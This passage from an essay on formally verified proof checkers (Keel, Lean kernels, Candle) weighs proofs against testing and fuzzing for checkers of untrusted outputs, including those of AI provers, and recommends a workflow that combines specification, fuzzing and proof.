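Later changes can take much less work. The researchers added 13 equations to Keel's table with 633 lines of Lean and no changes to its C functions, and rechecking everything took less than five minutes. A patch that makes the checker unsound also breaks the proof, whereas testers have to repeat their search after a patch and may miss a new bug.

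A verified checker doesn't have to be slow. Inside Linux, Keel processed certificates 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker, and it loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 test files.

AI has also weakened the old objection that verification takes too much work. It helped write the proofs for Keel, and it wrote lean-zip and its proofs. But in both projects it was fairly clear what correct behaviour was, and AI may help less when people can't agree on that.

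Proof is a better use of effort than testing for a small core that applies fixed rules to millions of hostile outputs. Once the easy bugs are gone, doubling the number of tests at best roughly halves the remaining risk from an attacker that searches the same way the tests do, while a proof removes every error that its theorem covers. Testing is better for code that changes every week, and it is the only practical way to check many of the parts that a proof assumes are correct, such as the runtime, the processor and the specification.

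Some testing should also come before the proof, because trying to prove a faulty checker sound wastes effort on bugs that a fuzzer could find in an hour. Operators should write the specification first, have a model compare the code with it, and fuzz the checker until it stops turning up easy bugs. They can then prove the core correct and keep testing the compiled program.

The choice of logic also affects the effort required. If a safety property needs only fixed-width arithmetic, a gatekeeper can use a checker like Keel and avoid most of Lean's complexity. More general mathematics needs a stronger logic. Candle has the most complete guarantee for this kind of mathematics, but many AI provers write proofs for Lean and would lose much of what they have learned by switching. Operators who stay with Lean should include one of its new verified kernels among the checkers that must all accept an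 output, and keep attacking the code around them.
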